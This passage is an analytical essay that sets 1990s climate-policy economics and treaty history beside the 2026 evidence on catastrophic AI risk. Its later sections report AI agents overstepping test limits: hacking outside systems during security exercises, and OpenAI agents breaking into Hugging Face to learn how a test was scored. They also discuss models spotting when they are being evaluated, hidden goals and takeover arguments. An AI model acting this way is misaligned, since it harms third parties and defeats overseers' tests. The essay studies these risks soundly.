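Here e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Nordhaus set pure time preference at 3% a year. Cline thought it should be zero, because he saw no reason to count people for less if they are born later. With e at 1.5 and growth at 1%, his discount rate was 1.5%, or about 2% after an adjustment for lost investment.

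At a pure time preference of 3% a year, one dollar today is worth as much as about $370 (1.03²⁰⁰) to equally rich people 200 years from now. When Cline lowered the rate in the DICE model from 3% to 0.5%, the best emissions cut for 2100 rose from about 14% to about 50%. At zero, it was close to the cut in his own programme.

Nordhaus replied that a rate of zero did not fit the interest rates people accept. Cline answered that safe government bills had earned only 0.3% a year after inflation over the previous sixty years, and that markets could not settle a question of fairness between generations. Nordhaus is right that a society with better investments available could make future people richer by choosing those instead. But it would have to leave the proceeds to them, and no institution could guarantee this for 200 years.

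Cline's case for strong action depended on his attitude to risk as well as his discount rate. In his central estimate, the benefits were only 0.7 times the costs, too low to justify his programme even at his discount rate. They rose to 1.3 times the costs when he applied the insurance argument, giving more weight to the possibility of high damage than to the possibility of low damage.

Later work moved towards Cline's position. *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, a reassessment of Nordhaus's 1991 article, used his DICE model to show that strong controls are best if warming slows economic growth, if damage rises steeply with temperature and if the model accounts for risk. These changes are plausible, but in 1992 scientists had not detected warming's effect on economic growth, and negotiators could not have used DICE to determine which assumptions about the future were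 right.

None of these calculations took into account whether human-caused warming had been detected. Nordhaus assumed in 1991 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3 °C. His results depended on damage, cost and discounting, so proof that people had caused the previous century's warming would not have changed them directly.

The economists also disagreed less about the 1990s than about the following century. Cline wanted moderate action in the first decade while scientists checked the evidence. Alan Manne and Richard Richels, who studied how governments should act while still learning, recommended a hedging strategy, a limited early cut that leaves room to do more or less later. According to Cline, their strategy cut emissions by about 12% by 2000 from what they would otherwise have been, and the cut in Nordhaus's model was 9% by 1995. Cline estimated that returning to 1990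 levels by 2000, the aim in the convention, would require a cut of 10 to 15%.

That agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the aim covered only developed countries. At the time, they produced roughly two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so the aim amounted to a global cut of perhaps 7 to 10%. That was still close to what the most cautious of these economists recommended.

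### A worked example

A simplified example helps explain how people with such different views could support the same first step. Suppose warming turns out to be either mild, and does no damage, or bad, and causes a loss of 10. A measure that prevents the whole loss is worth taking if

probability of the bad case × 10 > cost of the measure

If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking when the probability of the bad case exceeds 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the measure costs 5 and falls to 1% if it costs 0.1.

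Three ministers might put the probability at 15%, 40% and 80%. Despite their disagreement about the science, all three should accept the measure that costs 1, but only the third should accept the one that costs 5. In 1992 the IPCC had given governments no probability for severe warming. This mattered little for a modest commitment, which almost any reasonable figure would justify. A strict commitment needed a better estimate, and people who disagreed about the probability had good reason to disagree about whether to make it.

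The example overstates the value of cheap measures because it assumes that they prevent the whole loss. If a measure that costs 1 prevents a loss of only 3, the threshold rises from 10% to 33%. If it prevents a loss of only 1, it breaks even only when the bad case is certain. By the calculation above, a 10% cut for a decade would have prevented very little warming, so supporters of the convention had to argue that such a cut would make later action easier.

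#### Adding the choice to wait

Governments can also wait, learn which case is true and then decide. Suppose the probability of the bad case is 40% and full protection costs 5. A government that has to choose without learning more should do nothing, because the expected loss of 4 is less than the cost of protection. If it could learn the truth immediately, it would pay for protection only in the bad case, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The information is therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2.

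If the answer comes years later, some of the damage may no longer be preventable. Suppose this unavoidable damage is 4. In the bad case, the government pays 5 for protection and still loses 4, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and the information is worth only 0.4. Research is therefore most valuable if it is quick, and late answers are less useful because the climate responds slowly.

A hedging strategy costs 1 at the start and, in this example, saves 3 later in the bad case, perhaps because companies have built fewer coal plants in the meantime:

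| Strategy | Cost in mild case | Cost in bad case | Expected cost at 40% | Expected cost at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Wait, then act if necessary | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Hedge, then act if necessary | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Full protection now | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, waiting is best if the probability of the bad case is below one-third, hedging if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and full protection if it is higher. I chose the numbers to show the pattern, and different ones would move the boundaries. If the research never produced an answer, for instance, waiting would be no better than never acting.

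The example omits much that mattered in 1992. Real warming has many possible outcomes, some catastrophic, and costs are uncertain too. Adding up losses also leaves out risk aversion and discounting, two issues on which Nordhaus and Cline disagreed.

The most important omission is that a country bears the cost of its own emissions cut but shares the benefits with many others. Suppose a country pays 1 to prevent a global loss of 10, of which it would have suffered a tenth. The cut is worthwhile for the world if the probability of that loss is above 10%, but the country itself only breaks even if the loss is certain. Better evidence can therefore make a cut more attractive to the world without persuading any one country to make it. Each country also needs a reason to believe that the others will make cuts too.

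### Did stronger evidence bring stronger policy?

If uncertainty about the cause of warming had been the main obstacle, policy should have become stricter as scientists became more confident. The record since 1992 does not follow that pattern closely:

| Date | What the IPCC had concluded about the cause | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | It had not detected the enhanced greenhouse effect | Adopted the convention, without binding targets |
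| April 1995 | No change | Agreed in Berlin to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries |
| July 1997 | A "discernible" human influence (November 1995) | The US Senate opposed a treaty with no commitments for developing countries |
| December 1997 | No change | Adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for developed countries |
| March 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming (January 2001) | President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto |
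| December 2015 | Human influence "extremely likely" the dominant cause (2013) | Adopted the Paris Agreement, in which each country sets its own target |
| January 2026 | Human influence "unequivocal" (2021) | The United States announced that it would leave the convention |

The Berlin Mandate came before the IPCC first found a human influence on climate. The American government had argued for binding targets even earlier. In a White House policy review from about February 1993, published by the National Security Archive (2015), officials treated climate change as likely and asked mainly "how much, how fast and with what effect for specific regions".

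The 1995 finding may still have helped. In Geneva in July 1996 the United States called publicly for a "realistic, verifiable and binding" target, and delegates there argued over how to acknowledge the IPCC's new report. The problem was harder to dismiss once scientists and governments had agreed on the finding. But the administration already favoured binding targets, so the finding probably did more to help it argue for them than to persuade it to support them.

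#### The Senate and Kyoto

The American Senate became less willing to accept a strong treaty after the finding. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed any agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

This dispute was about who would pay and whether other countries' emissions would grow. Industry groups campaigned on the same point, and some officials in the Clinton administration suspected they had invented it as a "red herring", according to the National Security Archive. Some opponents probably did use it that way. But developing countries' emissions were growing, and a treaty that left them out could not have stabilised concentrations for long. Developing countries, however, refused to accept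 limits before rich countries had cut their own emissions, and they could point to the Berlin Mandate, which ruled out new commitments for them in that round of talks.

The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. President Clinton never sent it to the Senate because he knew he would lose. His successor rejected it two months after the IPCC had strengthened its finding.

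In 2010 governments began to move away from Kyoto's division between developed and developing countries. In Paris five years later, they agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5 °C. Each country decides its own contribution and should make it more ambitious every five years, as Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* explains. More countries take part than under Kyoto, but international law does not require any of them to meet its target. Whether that is stronger policy depends on how one weighs wider participation against binding limits.

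#### What happened to emissions

Developed countries met the aim of returning their combined emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. According to the convention secretariat's figures, the total in 2000 was about 3% lower than in 1990. But emissions in the former communist countries had fallen by more than a third as their industries collapsed, while emissions in the other developed countries had risen by about 8%, including a rise of about 14% in the United States. The aim was therefore met mainly because of an economic collapse that had nothing to do with climate policy.

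The Global Carbon Project estimates that worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. Much of the growth came from China and other developing countries, as the American officials of 1992 had predicted.

Emissions might have grown faster without the treaties, so these totals do not prove that the treaties achieved nothing. By 2023, the European Union had cut its emissions by more than a third from the 1990 level. Countries with the same scientific reports followed very different paths, which suggests that evidence matters less than energy resources, domestic politics and expectations about other countries. Better evidence may have been necessary for some of the stricter policies, but it was not enough to produce them everywhere.

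### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the convention, along with more than sixty other international bodies and agreements. The administration called them "contrary to the interests of the United States" and accused many of them of promoting "radical climate policies". The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January, but it remains a party to the convention until its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) described that withdrawal as pending in mid-November 2026.

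In practice, the United States had largely stopped acting as a party to the convention. According to Just Security, in 2025 it stayed away from important meetings and failed to submit its required emissions report. Reporting was one of the few definite duties it had accepted in 1992, and the convention gave other governments no effective way to enforce it.

American lawyers disagree about whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty it has approved. The Constitution explains how to join a treaty but not how to leave one. Nevitt and Patel (2026) report in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that most scholars accept that a president may withdraw without the Senate if the withdrawal follows international law and Congress has not restricted it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving should require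 the same kind of approval as joining.

The courts have avoided deciding whether a president has the power to withdraw from a treaty. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's withdrawal from a defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 2002 a lower court declined to rule on a similar case. Anyone who sued over the climate convention would also have to show a right to sue, which legal scholars told E&E News would probably be difficult (*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*).

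A later president could rejoin quickly. The convention admits a state 90 days after it deposits the necessary document, and the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the convention may join, takes another 30 days. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid. They draw on the work of the law professor Jean Galbraith, who co-wrote the Just Security article, so the two articles are not independent support for this view. Congress could cancel the 1992 approval before a new president used it.

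In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by another 1.2 °C even if countries kept their promises, about 0.1 °C more than it had projected a year earlier. It attributed the higher estimate to the American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground in fight against climate change* (2026).

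## The evidence on AI risk compared with the climate evidence of 1990

The AI risk that people compare with climate change is a worldwide catastrophe. Developers might lose control of very capable systems that then act against human interests, or people might use such systems to do enormous harm, such as by making biological weapons or attacking essential computer networks. Neither has happened. Fraud, job losses and other harms that AI may already be causing are easier to study, but they are weak evidence of whether a catastrophe is likely.

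### The theory of unintended goals

The usual argument that humans could lose control of AI starts from how developers make the models. They adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing a goal into the software. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but might lead to very different actions in a new situation.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a strong version of this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI. They argue that progress will not stop at the human level. As evidence they cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They think a superhuman system would very probably pursue goals, and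 very probably the wrong ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can switch the system off, so the system would have a reason to take power from people. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with current methods.

This argument has no equivalent of the forcing calculation, which converted a measured concentration of carbon dioxide into watts per square metre with an error of less than a fifth. No formula converts a measured property of an AI model into the probability that it has dangerous goals. The closest equivalent is "scaling laws", which researchers can use to predict fairly accurately how much better a model will get at predicting text if its developers use more computing power. But researchers can't use these laws to predict what the model will do with its abilities.

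*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on AI as Normal Technology, a website run by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. They can do this because an asteroid is a purely physical system, as is carbon dioxide's absorption of infrared radiation. The risk from AI also depends on what companies, governments and criminals do.

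The theory of AI risk is also less definite than climate theory was about the direction of the effect. The IPCC could argue that negative feedbacks would reduce warming but could not turn it into cooling. A more capable AI model might be more dangerous, but it might also understand its instructions better or help people supervise other models. Researchers have to find out by observation which effect is larger.

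Even researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about how it would arise. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), an online discussion published in November, Rohan Subramani thought it about 90% likely that current models do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he thought it about 80% likely that this would remain true up to early superhuman systems. But he still believed that rare failures could make the risk of an existential catastrophe greater than 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that most of the danger came from systems with consistently wrong goals. The two views call for different evidence, since a test that shows good behaviour in 999 cases out of 1,000 is reassuring if Cotton-Barratt is right, but much less so if Subramani is.

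A different objection concerns reliability. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, are far more capable than they are dependable, and that this protects people from a takeover for now, though he does not expect the gap to last. For example, if an agent gets each step of a 200-step plan right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, the whole plan succeeds only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A seemingly small improvement could therefore remove the protection, and agents that can notice and repair their errors depend less on getting every step right.

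The theory of misuse is simpler because it does not require the model to have goals. It requires that someone wants to do harm, that the model supplies a skill that person lacks, and that the safeguards fail. Researchers can test each of these conditions separately. Safeguards have already failed to some extent. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its screening for eleven months, and it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is about the company's safety report. A failed safeguard does not show that anyone was close to making a weapon, but the mechanism is familiar from other technologies and requires less speculation than a takeover by AI.

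### The trend in capability

AI researchers have no record as simple as Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide. Their best-known substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR finds this point by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is

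chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

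Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) confirmed when it revised its set of tasks in January. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the old rate, their horizon would now be only about seven hours.

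A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year, whereas carbon dioxide in 1990 was increasing by half a percent a year. The two figures are hard to compare because AI capability has no unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but one more point on an AI test may be a trivial improvement or a very large one. Time horizons are measured in hours but have the same weakness, because nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from 16 to 32.

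The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time too. Keeling knew both the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and its rate of increase much more precisely than this.

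#### From software tests to other work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest for such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks that require judgment too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year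 earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. METR's trend is so steep that a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work grew as fast as the one on METR's tasks, it would be only a year and a half behind. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly and that the gap is therefore widening. His evidence for this at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, a short period for judging a trend.

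#### Extrapolation as a forecast

People who forecast AI capability mostly extend a trend, because they have nothing like the physics in a climate model to explain why the trend holds. The method has done reasonably well over short periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was far too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original figure. The match is loose because METR had changed the tasks and the March horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

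Nobody has made a forecast of harm from AI that can be checked against later events, as the temperature projections of Hansen and the IPCC were. The trend in time horizons implies that models will be able to do longer tasks, but it can't be used to predict how many people will be hurt or when.

### Whether capability is a measure of hazard

An AI model's capability doesn't measure its hazard in the way that the concentration of carbon dioxide measures radiative forcing, the gas's effect on the Earth's energy balance. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it and why, but a capable model may be harmless or dangerous depending on its goals, its safeguards and who can use it. For example, skill at finding flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help a defender repair the flaws first.

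An AI system's capability limits the hazard it poses, because a system that cannot carry out a long plan cannot seize control by means of one. When METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models was low, they agreed mainly because they judged the models not capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. If they are right, rapid growth in capability is weakening the main reason to think the risk is low, though it is not evidence of what will happen once that reason is gone.

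Capability may also speed up its own growth, since AI models now do part of the work of developing new ones. This resembles the water vapour feedback, which multiplies the warming from carbon dioxide by about 1.6. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The two numbers measure different things, because water vapour increases the eventual amount of warming, while AI research by AI increases the rate of progress. No physical law sets a point at which that rate must level off, though the research could still run short of computing power or good ideas.

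Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

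AI companies do not have to be this secretive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld little that affected the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside the four companies. Still, a sceptic today has to take much of the best evidence on AI risk on trust, whereas a sceptical physicist in 1990 could recalculate the forcing from published measurements.

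### What direct tests can show

AI researchers can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, change one detail and compare the results, whereas climate scientists had only one Earth and could not double its carbon dioxide to see what happened. In principle, this lets AI researchers study dangerous behaviour before it causes a disaster, without waiting decades for a signal to emerge from natural variability.

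Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest attempts to judge the risk of catastrophe from such tests. It divides the case that the company's models are safe into numbered claims and grades most of them in words. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden goals that affect its behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be deceptive, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It would consider such goals only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one of these alone.

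Combining the four kinds of evidence is reasonable only if they could fail separately. Suppose someone initially gives hidden goals a 10% chance, and each kind of evidence would look this reassuring half as often if the goals existed as if they didn't. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 0.7%. If they all depend on the same tests, and so count as one, it falls only to about 5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a verbal grade is hard to check, which was also a fault of the IPCC's 1990 summary.

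In October, METR staff assessed this part of Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. The reviewers' conclusion resembles Wigley and Barnett's view of the temperature record, that the evidence was consistent with a small effect but too weak to exclude a large one.

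Direct tests also have a problem that temperature measurements do not, because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This makes good results less informative, especially if training on similar tests has taught the model how to pass, though it does not prove that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

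Tests are also limited to existing models. One weakness Anthropic lists in its case is that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Climate modellers had a similar problem, because their corrections to the exchange of heat between air and sea were reliable only for an ocean close to the present one. But AI developers usually find out in months, rather than decades, whether their next model behaves differently.

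### The incidents of 2026

Some of the most useful evidence came from tests that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise that required it to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise could reasonably be between 11% and 35%.

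The figure applies only to those conditions. Anthropic had earlier found four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during other security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records of model activity, which found no other cases as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate either, because only 2% of the records showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic used Claude to read that 2%, so the search depended on the same family of models that it was investigating.

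In the best-known incident, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how the test was scored. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat this mainly as a security failure that known precautions would have prevented. They think it supports their view that agents' bad behaviour will become obvious while the agents are still far from able to do serious harm and are poor at hiding what they do. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. Many AI safety researchers conclude instead that more capable agents will learn to hide such behaviour.

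Both readings accept that the agents took these actions. The evidence here is much better than the temperature record of 1990, which did not show what had caused the warming. Investigators of an AI incident have a written record of the model's actions, and often of its reasoning, so they can identify the cause in weeks instead of decades. The incidents also confirm one of the theory's predictions, that a system trained to succeed at a task may use means its developers never approved.

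The AI incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe than the warming record was in 1990. The warming of the previous century was a small amount of what scientists feared, so they could extrapolate from it. Breaking into a website to improve a test score is not clearly a small-scale version of an AI catastrophe. To take over the world, a model would need much greater abilities, a reason to use them against people in general and a way past everybody who tried to stop it. The incidents provide some evidence about the first two and very little about the third. They do count against the claim that AI systems would never act outside their instructions.

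### Expert estimates of the danger

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events, spent months trying to change one another's minds. AI as Normal Technology's essay gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
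|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Among the AI experts, the upper-quartile estimate was 48 times the lower-quartile one. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Climate experts differed far less about the physical effect. In Morgan and Keith's interviews, their estimates varied by about a factor of two, apart from one outlier. The spread of the AI estimates is closer to the 20- to 30-fold gap that Nordhaus found between natural scientists' and economists' estimates of climate damage.

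The comparison is a little unfair to the AI experts because they were asked a harder question. Climate sensitivity is one of the steps that lead to harm, whereas an estimate of extinction risk covers every step, including whether anyone builds a sufficiently capable system, whether its goals are wrong and whether safeguards fail. Disagreements multiply, so if two people differ by a factor of two at each of five steps, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 32. Experts asked in 1990 for the chance that warming would destroy civilisation might have disagreed just as widely.

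The essay by AI as Normal Technology argues that these numbers are guesses with no authority, because there are no past events similar enough to supply a frequency and no theory from which to calculate a probability. It adds that a good record on other questions would not help, because forecasters are rarely penalized for exaggerating very small risks. In its example, one forecaster is perfect and another matches the first but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which is better by one common scoring rule. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the same assumptions, which is still far more than anyone will make.

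This is a good argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but not for replacing it with zero, which is also a guess. The essay notes that the low estimates have no better basis than the high ones, though it gives several reasons for suspecting that forecasters exaggerate. One is that people who fear AI may be more likely to study it. But those who doubt the danger may also be more likely to take jobs developing AI, so the direction of the bias is not obvious.

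The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and newer figures still differ. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The essay objects that most of the researchers invited did not reply, and that those who did may not be typical.

Individual estimates are higher still. Bensinger and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has suggested 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50%, which suggests that even one person's estimate can vary by a factor of five. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is more than 25 times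 the rate implied by the median expert's estimate in the tournament. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. None of these statements comes from a representative sample, and people with alarming views attract more attention.

### What the field agrees on

In 1990, governments had a single scientific assessment, whose summary their own delegates had approved. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty countries support. Independent experts control its content, and governments do not negotiate the summary line by line. The first edition, in January 2025, described opinions on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely. The second, in February 2026, judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control but were improving at some of the necessary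 skills. Both editions appeared before the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its own forty-member scientific panel on AI, which must report every year.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, says that AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but that experts disagree about how likely this is. It also describes the science of testing AI as immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR but was writing for herself, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and finds no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

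If AI researchers used the IPCC's headings of 1990, they could write under "we are certain" that models are improving very quickly at tasks with checkable answers and that models sometimes act outside their instructions. They could perhaps put forecasts of the next few months of progress on such tasks under "we predict". The probability of a catastrophe would have to go under "our judgement", and researchers would struggle to agree on a statement about it, whereas climate scientists in 1990 were at least certain of the direction of future warming.

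| Kind of evidence | Climate, 1990–92 | AI, 2026 | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physics gives the forcing from measured gas concentrations | A plausible argument about unintended goals, with no way to calculate the hazard | Climate |
| Measured trend | Carbon dioxide, in a fixed unit and open to checking | Time horizons that double in about 3.6 months, but are uncertain in level and do not measure hazard | Climate |
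| Projections | Physical models of temperature, with wide margins | Extended trends in capability, and no tested forecast of harm | Climate |
| Direct tests | Impossible on the whole planet | Repeatable, though models may recognise them | AI |
| Observed effects | Warming of 0.3 to 0.6 °C with no proven cause | Unauthorised actions traced to particular models, with limited harm | AI on the cause; neither on catastrophe |
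| Expert judgment | About twofold differences on warming and 20- to 30-fold on damage, in surveys from 1994–95 | A 48-fold difference between the quartiles of AI experts on extinction | Climate on the physical effect; both weak on harm |
| Joint assessment | Shared findings in a summary that governments approved | Agreement that severe harm is possible, but not on how likely it is | Climate |

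## Whether the climate convention is a precedent for AI policy

The convention is a precedent for AI policy only if the reasons governments had in 1992 also apply to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have described what they think a government needs before it restricts people because it fears a catastrophe. They were writing about AI, but their standard is a useful test of the precedent because governments in 1992 did not fully meet it either.

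### The demand for a justified probability

In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic to accept a probability in only three ways. The forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, as a car insurer does (induction), calculate the probability from a model of the world that both accept (deduction), or point to a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI have none of these supports.

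Narayanan and Kapoor write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from publishing their models for anyone to download, the people who lose by it deserve an explanation, and a probability that nobody can justify is not an adequate one. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They also warn against multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify stopping AI development, and the whole policy would then depend on the guess.

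They still favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. In a longer 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommended making society more resilient, for example through better defences against hacking and a duty to report incidents. They opposed confining advanced AI to a few trusted developers because they thought this would create single points of failure.

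Forecasters can reasonably reply that governments also have to plan for nuclear war without a good record of past cases from which to estimate the risk. A stated probability is clearer than "unlikely", which different officials will interpret differently, and people who state one can also say in advance what would change their minds. These are good reasons to collect forecasts and use them to decide what to watch, but weaker reasons to impose a large burden on someone who rejects the estimates.

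Narayanan and Kapoor also fail to meet their own standard when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader objected in a comment below the essay, this claim is uncertain too, and it has no better basis in past cases or accepted theory than the estimates they criticise.

### How climate would have done in 1992

| Basis | Warming from added carbon dioxide, 1992 | Damage from that warming, 1992 | AI catastrophe, 2026 |
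|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Weak: no earlier warm period had the same cause | Weak: no modern society had lived through 3 °C of warming | Weak: incidents so far are small and may be of a different kind |
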